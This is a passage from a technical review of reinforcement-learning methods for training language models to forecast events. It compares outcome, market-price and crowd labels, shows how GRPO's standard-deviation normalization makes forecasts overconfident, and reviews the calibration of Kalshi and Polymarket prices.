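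Other teams have trained successfully on outcomes alone. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 Polymarket outcomes, described earlier, was as large as the largest model in Levy's Wikipedia experiment. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 outcomes, with the Brier score as the reward and no normalization. On a Metaculus scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the leading general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points. These results suggest that outcomes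 are not always too noisy to train on, though these models had more questions or better information than Levy's.

Levy has since switched to outcomes. A later post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, reports large gains from training DeepSeek V3.1, a much bigger model, with search tools that return only material from before the question date. Levy writes that training on the prices of busy markets quickly improves forecasts on similar questions but generalizes poorly to others. Levy suggests this is because people write a lot about such markets, so the model learns to find somebody else's forecast online instead of reasoning for itself. This is a plausible drawback of price labels, and a test on the same kind of market would miss it. But Levy changed the model, the tools and the questions along with the label, so the post offers a practitioner's judgment of the label's effect rather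 than a measurement.

### Win rates from past games

A past frequency can also serve as a label. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at any point in an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball will win. They judge the forecasts against the betting market but don't use it as a label.

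Singh and colleagues' training failed when the reward compared each forecast with the game's result. One cause was noise, because every play in a game gets the same label. If a team comes back from a 5% chance to win, even the play where it had that 5% chance is labeled 1. The other cause was damage to the model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts all the text that led to a reward, so after an upset it reinforces whatever argument came before a high forecast for the winner, whether or not the argument was sound. They found that optimizing the final probability this way made the reasoning incoherent.

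To reduce the noise, they replaced the result with a win rate over similar past game states. As an illustration, suppose teams that had the ball and a three-point lead with five minutes left won 150 of 200 past games. The label is then 0.75, whoever wins today. If the games are independent, its standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with 0.43 for a single result. (The 200 cases must come from different games, because plays in one game share a result. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026), a study of cricket, resamples whole innings instead of single balls for the same reason.)

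Two methods protected the reasoning from the training updates. In direct prediction, the model gives a probability without writing any reasoning. With a gradient mask, the model still reasons in text, but training adjusts only how it produces the final number. The model trained with the mask still wrote reasoning that led to its forecast.

The direct-prediction model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had no training on the task. But the frontier model had the same Brier score as the direct-prediction model, and so did a tabular estimator, a conventional method using the same inputs. By Murphy's decomposition, a forecaster with worse calibration but an equal Brier score must be better at separating likely wins from unlikely ones. If the calibration gap is more than noise, a simple recalibration of the frontier model might therefore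 give it a better Brier score than the trained model. The market's Brier score was slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the models lacked.

The final model's success doesn't by itself show how much the win-rate label contributed, because protecting the reasoning, which addresses a separate problem, may also have helped. Separating the two effects requires comparing single results with win rates as labels while protecting the reasoning in both cases.

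### The bias from grouping similar states

A win rate can hide the same kind of error as the market that always traded at 0.7. Suppose strong and weak teams reach a game state equally often, and from there strong teams win 80% of the time and weak teams 50%. The win rate for that state is 0.65, which is off by 0.15 for both groups.

This does no harm if the policy can't tell the teams apart. But if its input includes the teams' names, training on past frequencies makes it ignore them, whereas training on actual results would make it give strong teams a higher chance of winning. Past frequencies are therefore safest when games are grouped by all the information in the policy's input. This quickly becomes impossible as the input grows, because if it includes the news, for example, there are no past games with the same news.

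The cricket study describes the state of a run chase by a few scoreboard numbers and notes that betting markets price the same states using finer information, such as who is playing, how the pitch behaves and what the live broadcast shows. It also finds that a simple one-feature model carries over between eras better than its exact model. This suggests a further risk, that win rates from old games can be wrong once a sport changes.

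Narrower groups reduce the bias but contain fewer games, so the labels are noisier. Splitting the 200 games in the illustration above into ten groups of 20 raises the standard error from 0.03 to about 0.10. American football has thousands of recorded plays that can be grouped this way. A question about whether a particular government will fall by June has far fewer comparable past cases, and the label depends largely on which ones are chosen as similar.

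### Learning from the crowd's agreement

Dai and colleagues train a one-billion-parameter model, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, to correct larger models' forecasts. They train it on both outcomes and crowd forecasts, and its only inputs are the question and the larger model's forecast.

The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible event probabilities, built from Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean is the forecast, and the variance measures the uncertainty in that forecast. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.20. A single yes or no can't distinguish them, because both give a yes a 0.6 chance. Dai and colleagues therefore train the mean on outcomes with the logarithmic score, and train the whole distribution to match a histogram of human forecasts. The calibrator mixes five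 Beta curves so that it can represent a crowd whose forecasts cluster around different probabilities.

For Metaculus questions, the histogram shows how far individual forecasters disagreed. Polymarket has only a price, so its histogram shows prices over the life of the market. A wide Polymarket histogram means that the price moved a lot, perhaps because of news, even if traders agreed with one another at every moment.

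They had 11,355 resolved questions from the two sites. They trained on 7,824 that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the results for four of the seven language models that supplied initial forecasts.

| Source of initial forecast | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, outcomes | Brier, outcomes and crowd | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, outcomes | ECE, outcomes and crowd |
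|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Most of the improvement came from outcomes. Adding the crowd lowered the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003 for each of the seven models, and it lowered ECE for four and raised it for three. The seven Brier gains are not independent evidence, because all the comparisons use the same test questions. If two sets of forecasts typically differ by 0.1, chance alone shifts the difference in their Brier scores by roughly 0.002 on a test of this size.

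Only 17% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who knew that and always said 0.17 would score 0.141. All four uncorrected models in the table did worse. Ordinary Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to past outcomes, scored 0.129 when applied to Claude's forecasts.

The human crowd scored 0.061 on the test questions, far better than any model. Some of that lead may come from news that the language models didn't have. Three quarters of the test questions are from Polymarket, and an average price over the life of a market includes late prices, which reflect that news.

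Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator on crowd labels alone, keeping the questions, the initial forecasts and the calibrator's design unchanged. This comes close to an experiment in which only the labels differ. Crowd labels gave a Brier score of 0.125 and outcomes 0.127 with Claude's forecasts as input, and 0.137 and 0.138 with Llama's. Crowd labels were somewhat better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but ECE was slightly lower with outcomes for both models (0.030 against 0.032 for Claude, and 0.049 against 0.063 for Llama). The two labels were about equally useful with nearly 8,000 questions and a good crowd.

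Forecasts to which the calibrator assigned higher variance also had worse Brier scores. This is partly a result of the formulas. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean μ is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), and the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast μ is μ(1 − μ). Both are largest near 0.5, so they would rise together even if the calibrator had learned nothing from the crowd's agreement. A better test would check whether higher variance predicts larger errors among questions with the same forecast.

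### What biased crowd labels did to the calibrator

Dai and colleagues then deliberately distorted the crowd's forecasts and trained the calibrator on the distorted forecasts together with the true outcomes. The results below use Claude's forecasts as input.

| Crowd forecasts used in training | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None, outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| Unaltered | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| Moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.174 |
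| Raised by 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.109 |
| Lowered by 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| Moved 1.5 times as far from 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| A quarter replaced with random numbers | 0.131 | 0.084 |
| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.138 |

Moving a forecast of 0.17 halfway to 0.5 raises it by 0.165, and the calibrator had an ECE of 0.174. Raising the crowd's forecasts by 0.1 produced an ECE of 0.109. The calibrator seems to have learned nearly the whole bias even though it also trained on correct outcomes, so equal weights in the formula evidently didn't give the two labels equal influence.

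The random replacements bias the forecasts upward. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so replacing a quarter of the forecasts raises the average forecast from 0.17 to about 0.25. That shift of 0.08 is close to the measured ECE of 0.084.

Distortions in the other direction did no harm. Dai and colleagues explain that 83% of the test events didn't happen, so pushing forecasts toward zero tended to push them toward the right answer. Many forecasts were probably near zero already and had little room to fall. If more of the test events had happened, the same overconfident labels might have made the forecasts much worse.

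### Judging labels by new outcomes

Brier scores on new outcomes are enough to compare two labels, because the events' uncertainty adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected score. The crowd-only experiment and the merger experiment by Jajal and colleagues both make this comparison. In the merger experiment, a mix of price and outcome did better as a label than the outcome alone.

A result on one set of questions may not hold on another, even with unbiased labels. Dai and colleagues tested Turtel and colleagues' outcome-trained model on both of their question collections. On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, it scored 0.137, better than the untrained Qwen3 32B model's 0.158. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, it scored 0.258, worse than the untrained model's 0.238 and slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. About half of the Kalshi questions concern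 financial markets.

The crowd-only experiment used the same number of training questions for both labels, so it can't show how large a training set must be before outcomes become better labels than prices. Finding that size would require training sets of several sizes drawn from the same questions. The crowd also forecast much better than the language models, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions compared with the models' average of 0.196. These experiments didn't test Lee and colleagues' proposal to label questions with a model's own later forecasts, which would be a weaker source of labels than the crowd.

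## Experiments on how training rules distort outcome rewards

Dai and colleagues trained a model on distorted crowd forecasts, and those labels made it miscalibrated. A model can also become miscalibrated when every label is an unbiased outcome and the reward is a proper score, because the training algorithm may rescale the reward before using it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first on simulated events with known probabilities and then on laboratory data.

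### Twenty categories with known probabilities

The experiment used 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories. All the questions in a category had the same event probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The forecaster, a minimal stand-in for a language model, received the category, chose one of 99 forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99, and received the logarithmic score for that forecast as its reward. It had a separate adjustable parameter for every combination of category and forecast, so its parameters allowed it to learn each category's probability to the nearest percentage point.

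Bereket and Leskovec trained it with four algorithms that compute the advantage differently: GRPO with standard-deviation normalization, GRPO without it, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other forecasts sampled for the same question, and PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward.

| Algorithm | Advantage | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
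|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GRPO without normalization | reward − group mean | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| RLOO | reward − mean of the others | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| PPO | reward − learned prediction | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half.

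Standard GRPO taught the model to forecast 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 50% and 0.99 for every category above it. Accuracy didn't suffer because every forecast was on the right side of 50%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these forecasts differ from them by 0.24 on average, which is almost exactly the measured ECE. Their expected Brier score would be about 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, while forecasting the true probabilities would score about 0.167.

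All of these algorithms except RLOO commonly use clipping, which limits how far the model can move when training reuses a batch. Bereket and Leskovec tried one and ten updates per batch, with a loose and a very tight limit. Standard GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239, and no other algorithm's rose above 0.008. This leaves the division by the standard deviation as the cause of GRPO's high calibration error.

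### What the division does to a proper score

Take an event with a probability of 0.80 and two sampled forecasts, 0.90 and 0.95. Under the Brier score, 0.95 does better by 0.0075 if the event happens and worse by 0.0925 if it doesn't. On average it does worse:

0.8 × 0.0075 − 0.2 × 0.0925 = −0.0125

Training should therefore favor 0.90, which is closer to the truth. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the forecast with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the difference in reward. The forecast of 0.95 gets the higher reward 80% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training pushes the model further above 0.80.

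Larger groups retain some information about the size of the differences. In the first GRPO example, the sampled forecasts were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for an event with a probability of 0.60. The standard deviation of their rewards is 0.165 if the answer is yes and 0.201 if it is no.

| Sampled forecast | Average advantage without normalization | Average advantage with normalization |
|---|---|---|
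| 0.3 | −0.055 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.11 |
| 0.6 | +0.035 | +0.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.005 | +0.10 |

The forecast of 0.6 still does best of the four, but training now reinforces 0.8 about as strongly as 0.5, when it should slightly discourage 0.8.

Write σ₁ for the spread (standard deviation) of the rewards when the answer is yes, and σ₀ for their spread when it is no. Normalization divides the yes rewards by σ₁ and the no rewards by σ₀, so the two outcomes no longer count in proportion to p and 1 − p. The forecast with the best expected reward becomes

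target = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

For p = 0.6, σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.3, the two terms are 6 and 1.33, and the target is 6/7.33, or about 0.82. A reward that counted yes outcomes three times as heavily as no outcomes would cause the same shift. After normalization, this weighted reward and the proper one produce identical advantages, so they have the same effect on training.

Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximate version of this result for yes/no questions. Ye and colleagues extended it to questions with any number of possible answers. Each answer's probability is divided by its reward spread, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Their proof assumes a fixed policy and a very large group, so it describes the direction of training at one moment, not where training ends.

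With several answers, the distortion can change which answer is favored instead of causing overconfidence. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and reward spreads of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, so the second answer replaces the first as the favorite. Ye and colleagues show that the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution whenever more likely answers have smaller spreads.

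### The feedback loop

A small bias grows because the spreads depend on the policy's current forecasts. Suppose all the forecasts sampled for a question are close to f. Under the Brier score, raising a forecast by a small amount d improves its reward by about 2(1 − f)d if the answer is yes and worsens it by about 2fd if the answer is no. The spread of rewards is therefore proportional to 1 − f after a yes and to f after a no. When f is above one half, rewards vary more after a no, so normalization shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain from being right.

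The table follows an event with a probability of 0.60.

| Forecasts cluster near | Spread after a no, relative to a yes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 2.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | 3.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.93 |

Training at first correctly moves the forecasts from 0.50 toward 0.60. By the time they cluster at 0.60, the target has moved to 0.69, and as they approach 0.69, it moves to 0.77. The target keeps rising ahead of the forecasts until they reach the highest forecast available. For an event with a probability below one half, the same process drives the forecasts toward zero. This matches the forecasts of 0.01 and 0.99 in the simulation, but it is the opposite of the collapse to 50% in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*.

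Switching to another proper score doesn't break the loop. Any smooth, strictly proper score has its best average when the forecast f equals the event probability p. At that point, the upward pull on the forecast after a yes, weighted by p, must cancel the downward pull after a no, weighted by 1 − p. The pull after a no must therefore be f/(1 − f) times as strong as the pull after a yes. When forecasts are tightly clustered, the spread of their rewards after a no and the spread after a yes are in the same ratio.

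Bereket and Leskovec checked the loop numerically for the logarithmic score and an event with probability 0.7. When the policy spread its forecasts evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the normalized advantages were close to the correct ones. When the forecasts clustered around the true probability, normalization overstated the advantage of overconfident forecasts. The error was even larger for a policy that was already very overconfident. They found a similar pattern with the Brier score.

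### A language model and a gene experiment

Their second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and data from a study in which researchers turned down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model estimated the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. It could answer with any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and it was tested on genes whose turning down it hadn't seen in training.

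| Algorithm | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.036 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the four models.

The size of the gap depends partly on when Bereket and Leskovec stopped training. They chose a point late in the run, where the three better-calibrated models did best on separate validation questions, and evaluated standard GRPO at the same point to see the effect of further training. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so a developer who stopped then would probably have got a less overconfident model. The test had only about 1,400 questions, so chance could account for much of the remaining ECE of 0.036.

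### AlphaBet and its normalization test

Ye and colleagues tested normalization on real forecasting questions with AlphaBet, a system that trains a language model to search for news, read articles, run calculations and then give a probability for each possible answer. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and used the 3,965 event-date pairs described earlier. The main version's reward was the Brier score without normalization.

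The test set had 230 later events, with 797 event-date pairs and about eight possible answers per event. The Brier score on this test sums the squared errors over all the answers, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. On the first test, the trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model that scored 0.624, but crowd forecasts from the same dates were still clearly better.

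Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from finding better articles and how much came from using them better. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to models without search tools. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. Replacing the untrained model's articles with the trained model's improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, the step that normalization distorts.

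The normalization test used four versions of the model, trained with either the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward, and with or without normalization. Each version made 3,188 forecasts.

| Reward | Normalized | Brier score | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
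| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both normalized versions scored worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. Invalid forecasts, which get the worst possible score, account for roughly half the Brier gap between the two versions trained with the Brier score. The versions trained with the logarithmic score had almost equal numbers of invalid forecasts, so nearly all of the 0.092 gap between them comes from the probabilities they gave.

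Ye and colleagues also compared the two versions on only the questions where both gave valid forecasts. Normalization still significantly worsened both scores, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the worsening was in reliability rather than resolution, and the normalized forecasts were too extreme. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so another run could give a somewhat different difference in scores.

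Other researchers have dropped normalization for similar reasons. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits it because the size of an update would otherwise depend on which forecasts happened to be in the group. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that normalization can turn small differences in reward into extreme updates. In a group of two, for example, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71 get the same advantages as forecasts of 0.20 and 0.90.

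### Polymarket questions and extreme forecasts

Turtel and colleagues had already noticed the problem when they trained their 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket outcomes. They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without normalization, ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their first experiments used 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later ones added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

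All 1,265 test questions came from Polymarket and had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The experiment also included precautions against leaked information. A missing forecast counted as a forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Training questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax | 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 110,000 | 0.190 | 0.062 |
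| GRPO without normalization | 110,000 | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | None | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | None | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, ReMax had the best Brier score and ECE. The combined ReMax forecasts beat o1's Brier score by a statistically significant margin, but the margin for GRPO without normalization narrowly missed significance. Chance could explain the ECE differences among the trained models, since the 95% interval for the ECE of the combined ReMax forecasts runs from 0.041 to 0.082.

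The effect of normalization is clearest in the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, which was 39.3% with standard GRPO and 7.9% without normalization. Many of the extreme forecasts from standard GRPO were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the standard GRPO model's reasoning gave an "almost zero" probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, but its forecast was exactly 0. In another, its reasoning put the probability at 1 "unless I'm missing something".

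Some Polymarket questions are near-certain, so a high share of extreme forecasts isn't necessarily a fault, and 7.9% could be too low. But a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 on an unresolved question gives zero probability to an outcome that could still happen.

Removing normalization sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese mid-reasoning or produce gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for non-English text, gibberish and missing explanations, and cut off very long inputs. With these changes and the larger training set, both problems lessened, and 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme. In Ye and colleagues' test, by contrast, the normalized version trained with the Brier score had far more invalid outputs than the unnormalized one, so dropping normalization doesn't always make training less stable.

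The trained models had worse Brier scores than the market, but their forecasts contained some information that its prices didn't reflect. A simulation bought one share on each question where a model's forecast was above the market price and sold one where it was below. After a one-cent charge per trade, trading on the forecasts of the model trained by GRPO without normalization made $54 on bets costing $428. The combined ReMax forecasts produced a profit of $52, and o1's produced $39. Nearly all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

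### Repeated passes over resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. A model that recognizes a question from an earlier pass scores best by forecasting its recorded outcome, 0 or 1. It can then earn a nearly perfect training reward without getting better at forecasting new events, and it learns to forecast with certainty.

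Other teams have repeated their questions without such a failure. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model for five passes over about 54,000 questions, and it became more accurate and better calibrated on later events. They varied the number of news excerpts shown with each question, which may have made individual questions harder to memorize. They found no notable difference between training on the questions in chronological order and in random order.

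Ye and colleagues also repeated their training data. Each training step drew 128 event-date pairs, so a run of 120 steps would use each of the 3,965 pairs about four times. They compared this with a version that had the same number of forecasts per step but kept only one date per event, which left 1,028 pairs. Over 120 steps, that version would use each pair about fifteen times. Its Brier score was 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version with several dates. The extra repetition might explain part of the difference, although they chose both models' stopping points using separate validation questions. None of these experiments varied only the number of passes through the data, so it isn't clear how many are safe.

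### Rewards for being right

Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The equivalent for a yes/no forecast is a reward of 1 for being on the correct side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the event probability is 0.6, every forecast above 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99. Moving forecasts further above 0.5 can still raise the average reward during training, because fewer sampled forecasts then fall below 0.5, where they earn only 0.4 on average. This reward gives no incentive to stop at 0.6.

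Chandak and colleagues tested this kind of reward on open-ended questions, such as who will become a country's next prime minister. Their eight-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, names one answer and gives a probability q that the answer is right. A reward for accuracy alone doesn't depend on q at all. They scored the forecasts with an adapted Brier score, where higher is better:

correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
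wrong answer: −q²

The model trained on accuracy alone scored below zero, so its stated probabilities did worse than a constant q = 0, which scores zero.

Training on the adapted Brier score alone had a different drawback, which was that it gave little reward for attempting hard questions. If an answer has probability c of being right and the model reports probability q, the expected score is 2cq − q². This is highest at q = c, where it equals c². If the best guess on a hard question has a 10% chance of being right, finding that guess and reporting 10% raises the expected score by only 0.01 compared with giving up. The model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of samples.

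Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding the accuracy reward to the Brier score. This raises the expected reward for the best guess on the hard question from 0.01 to c + c² = 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples. The extra reward doesn't depend on q, so q = c is still the best report. Accuracy improved, and the adapted Brier score was as good as with the Brier reward alone. An accuracy reward therefore doesn't harm calibration if the reward still includes a proper score to determine the probability.

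Small changes to a proper score can also make it improper. To avoid infinite logarithmic penalties, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. If an event has a probability of 0.0005, forecasts of 0.0005 and 0 then get the same penalty when it happens, but 0 scores slightly better when it doesn't. The model therefore gets the best expected score by giving a very unlikely event a probability of 0. The effect is tiny on most questions, and the Brier score doesn't need such a floor.

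### Calibration gains with other data and rewards

Three other projects trained on outcomes with a proper score in the reward, and all three reported better calibration.

| Project | Reward | Training questions | Change in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | Logarithmic score | 5,120 generated from news | ECE from 0.218 to 0.104 on Metaculus, and from 0.173 to 0.060 on generated questions |
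| OpenForecaster | Accuracy plus Brier score; Brier score alone for yes/no questions | 52,183 generated from news, about 2,000 from Metaculus | Better on new forecasting questions and on three general knowledge and reasoning tests |
| *FutureWorld* | Brier score | 500 new questions a day for eight days | ECE fell gradually in three small models |

In *Future-as-Label*, the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model had an ECE of 0.229 on Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the 0.218 from a single forecast. So averaging out the model's randomness doesn't explain the gain from training. With 293 Metaculus questions and 500 generated ones, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could expect an ECE of roughly 0.06 on the Metaculus set and 0.04 on the generated set. The trained model's ECE on the generated questions was already close to 0.04.

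*Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster both left out normalization. If *FutureWorld* kept it, the falling ECE would still be consistent with the feedback loop. The models may have started with errors that any training on outcomes would reduce, and eight days of training may have been too short for overconfidence to build up. About 36% of the questions had no available answer when the system checked, which left roughly 320 a day for training.

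The three projects show that outcome rewards can improve calibration on real questions. None of them included a second model that differed only in normalization, so the evidence about normalization comes from the direct comparisons by Bereket and Leskovec, Ye and colleagues, and Turtel and colleagues.

### When the model can't express the right forecast

Even an undistorted proper score produces calibrated forecasts only if the model can state the right probabilities. Suppose a model can forecast only 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. For an event with a probability of 0.65, its best forecast under the Brier score is 0.5, the closest of the three. If every event it forecasts at 0.5 has a probability of 0.65, about 65% of them will happen, and more training won't correct the error.

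The choice of score now also matters. For an event with a probability of 0.72, the Brier score favors a forecast of 0.9, while the logarithmic score favors 0.5 because it penalizes confident misses more heavily. If the model could output 0.72, both scores would favor that forecast.

According to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026), training on any strictly proper score recovers the true probabilities if the model can represent them and has enough data. In practice, these conditions usually aren't both met. The model's forecasts will then be biased, usually in a way that depends on the score, and it may sacrifice some calibration to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

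One study tested three kinds of model for forecasting wind speed in the United Kingdom, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks. None of them, including the most flexible, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for miscalibration at the extremes made those forecasts more reliable, but it worsened calibration and accuracy overall.

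## How well calibrated markets and language models have been

Training can make a model overconfident even when every label is an unbiased outcome, so the model's later forecasts may not be suitable as labels. Market prices may not be suitable either. Both have track records, which vary with the topic, the time before resolution and the price range.

### Market prices by topic and time to resolution

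*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* has the broadest record, covering 353 million trades in about 429,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The table gives its results for Kalshi. The slope is the number that multiplies a price's log-odds in the correction described earlier. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

| Topic | ECE | Slope, last hour | Slope, 12–24 hours | Slope, 2–7 days | Slope, over a month |
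|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.117 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Entertainment | 0.022 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 0.016 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.016 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Sports | 0.008 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

With an intercept of zero, a political price of 0.70 a few days before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. In weather markets, the error changes direction as resolution approaches. A price of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 more than a month ahead and 0.82 in the last hour. The ECE for weather is still only 0.016, perhaps partly because these errors offset each other when all the trades are pooled.

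The ECE for politics should be read with some caution because it weights each market by the number of shares traded, and Kalshi's 6,609 political markets cover far fewer separate events, so a few big elections can dominate the result. Prices too close to 50% also appear in Polymarket's political markets and in most kinds of political market on Kalshi, so a single odd election is unlikely to explain the pattern. The slopes come only from trades between 5 and 95 cents, so they provide no evidence about how well calibrated a price of 0.97 is.

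Prices for professional basketball are better calibrated. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, averaged Polymarket's pre-game prices for 1,136 markets on NBA winners in the 2026 season and found an ECE of 0.0275. With about ten bins, a perfectly calibrated source would score roughly 0.03 by chance on that many games. A correction fitted to earlier seasons added little, as one would expect if the prices were already well calibrated.

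*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found the same late error on Polymarket as on Kalshi. In markets on a day's maximum temperature, the favorite was heavily overpriced during the last 1 to 12 hours. Unlikely outcomes were overpriced mainly at longer horizons, and that error was nearly ten times smaller. A developer who waits for a late, confident weather price to use as a label would collect it when favorites are most overpriced.

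### Cheap contracts and favorites

Bettors have long paid too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, which economists call the favorite–longshot bias. If contracts that cost 5 cents pay out $1 only 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their money on average, and the opposite contracts, at 95 cents, pay out 97% of the time.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. It compares purchases below 10 cents (longshots) with purchases at 90 cents or more (favorites), and assumes that every buyer held until the market resolved. In the table, the error is the share of contracts that paid off minus the average price, in percentage points.

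| Weighting | Longshot return | Longshot error | Favorite return | Favorite error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every market equally | −6.3% | +0.24 | +0.28% | +0.27 |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 | +0.83% | +0.82 |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | +0.20 | +0.39% | +0.39 |

The longshot result depends on how one counts, because longshot returns were worse for events split into many markets, such as one for each candidate in an election, and for the events on which people spent the most. The pooled loss of 19.3% is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

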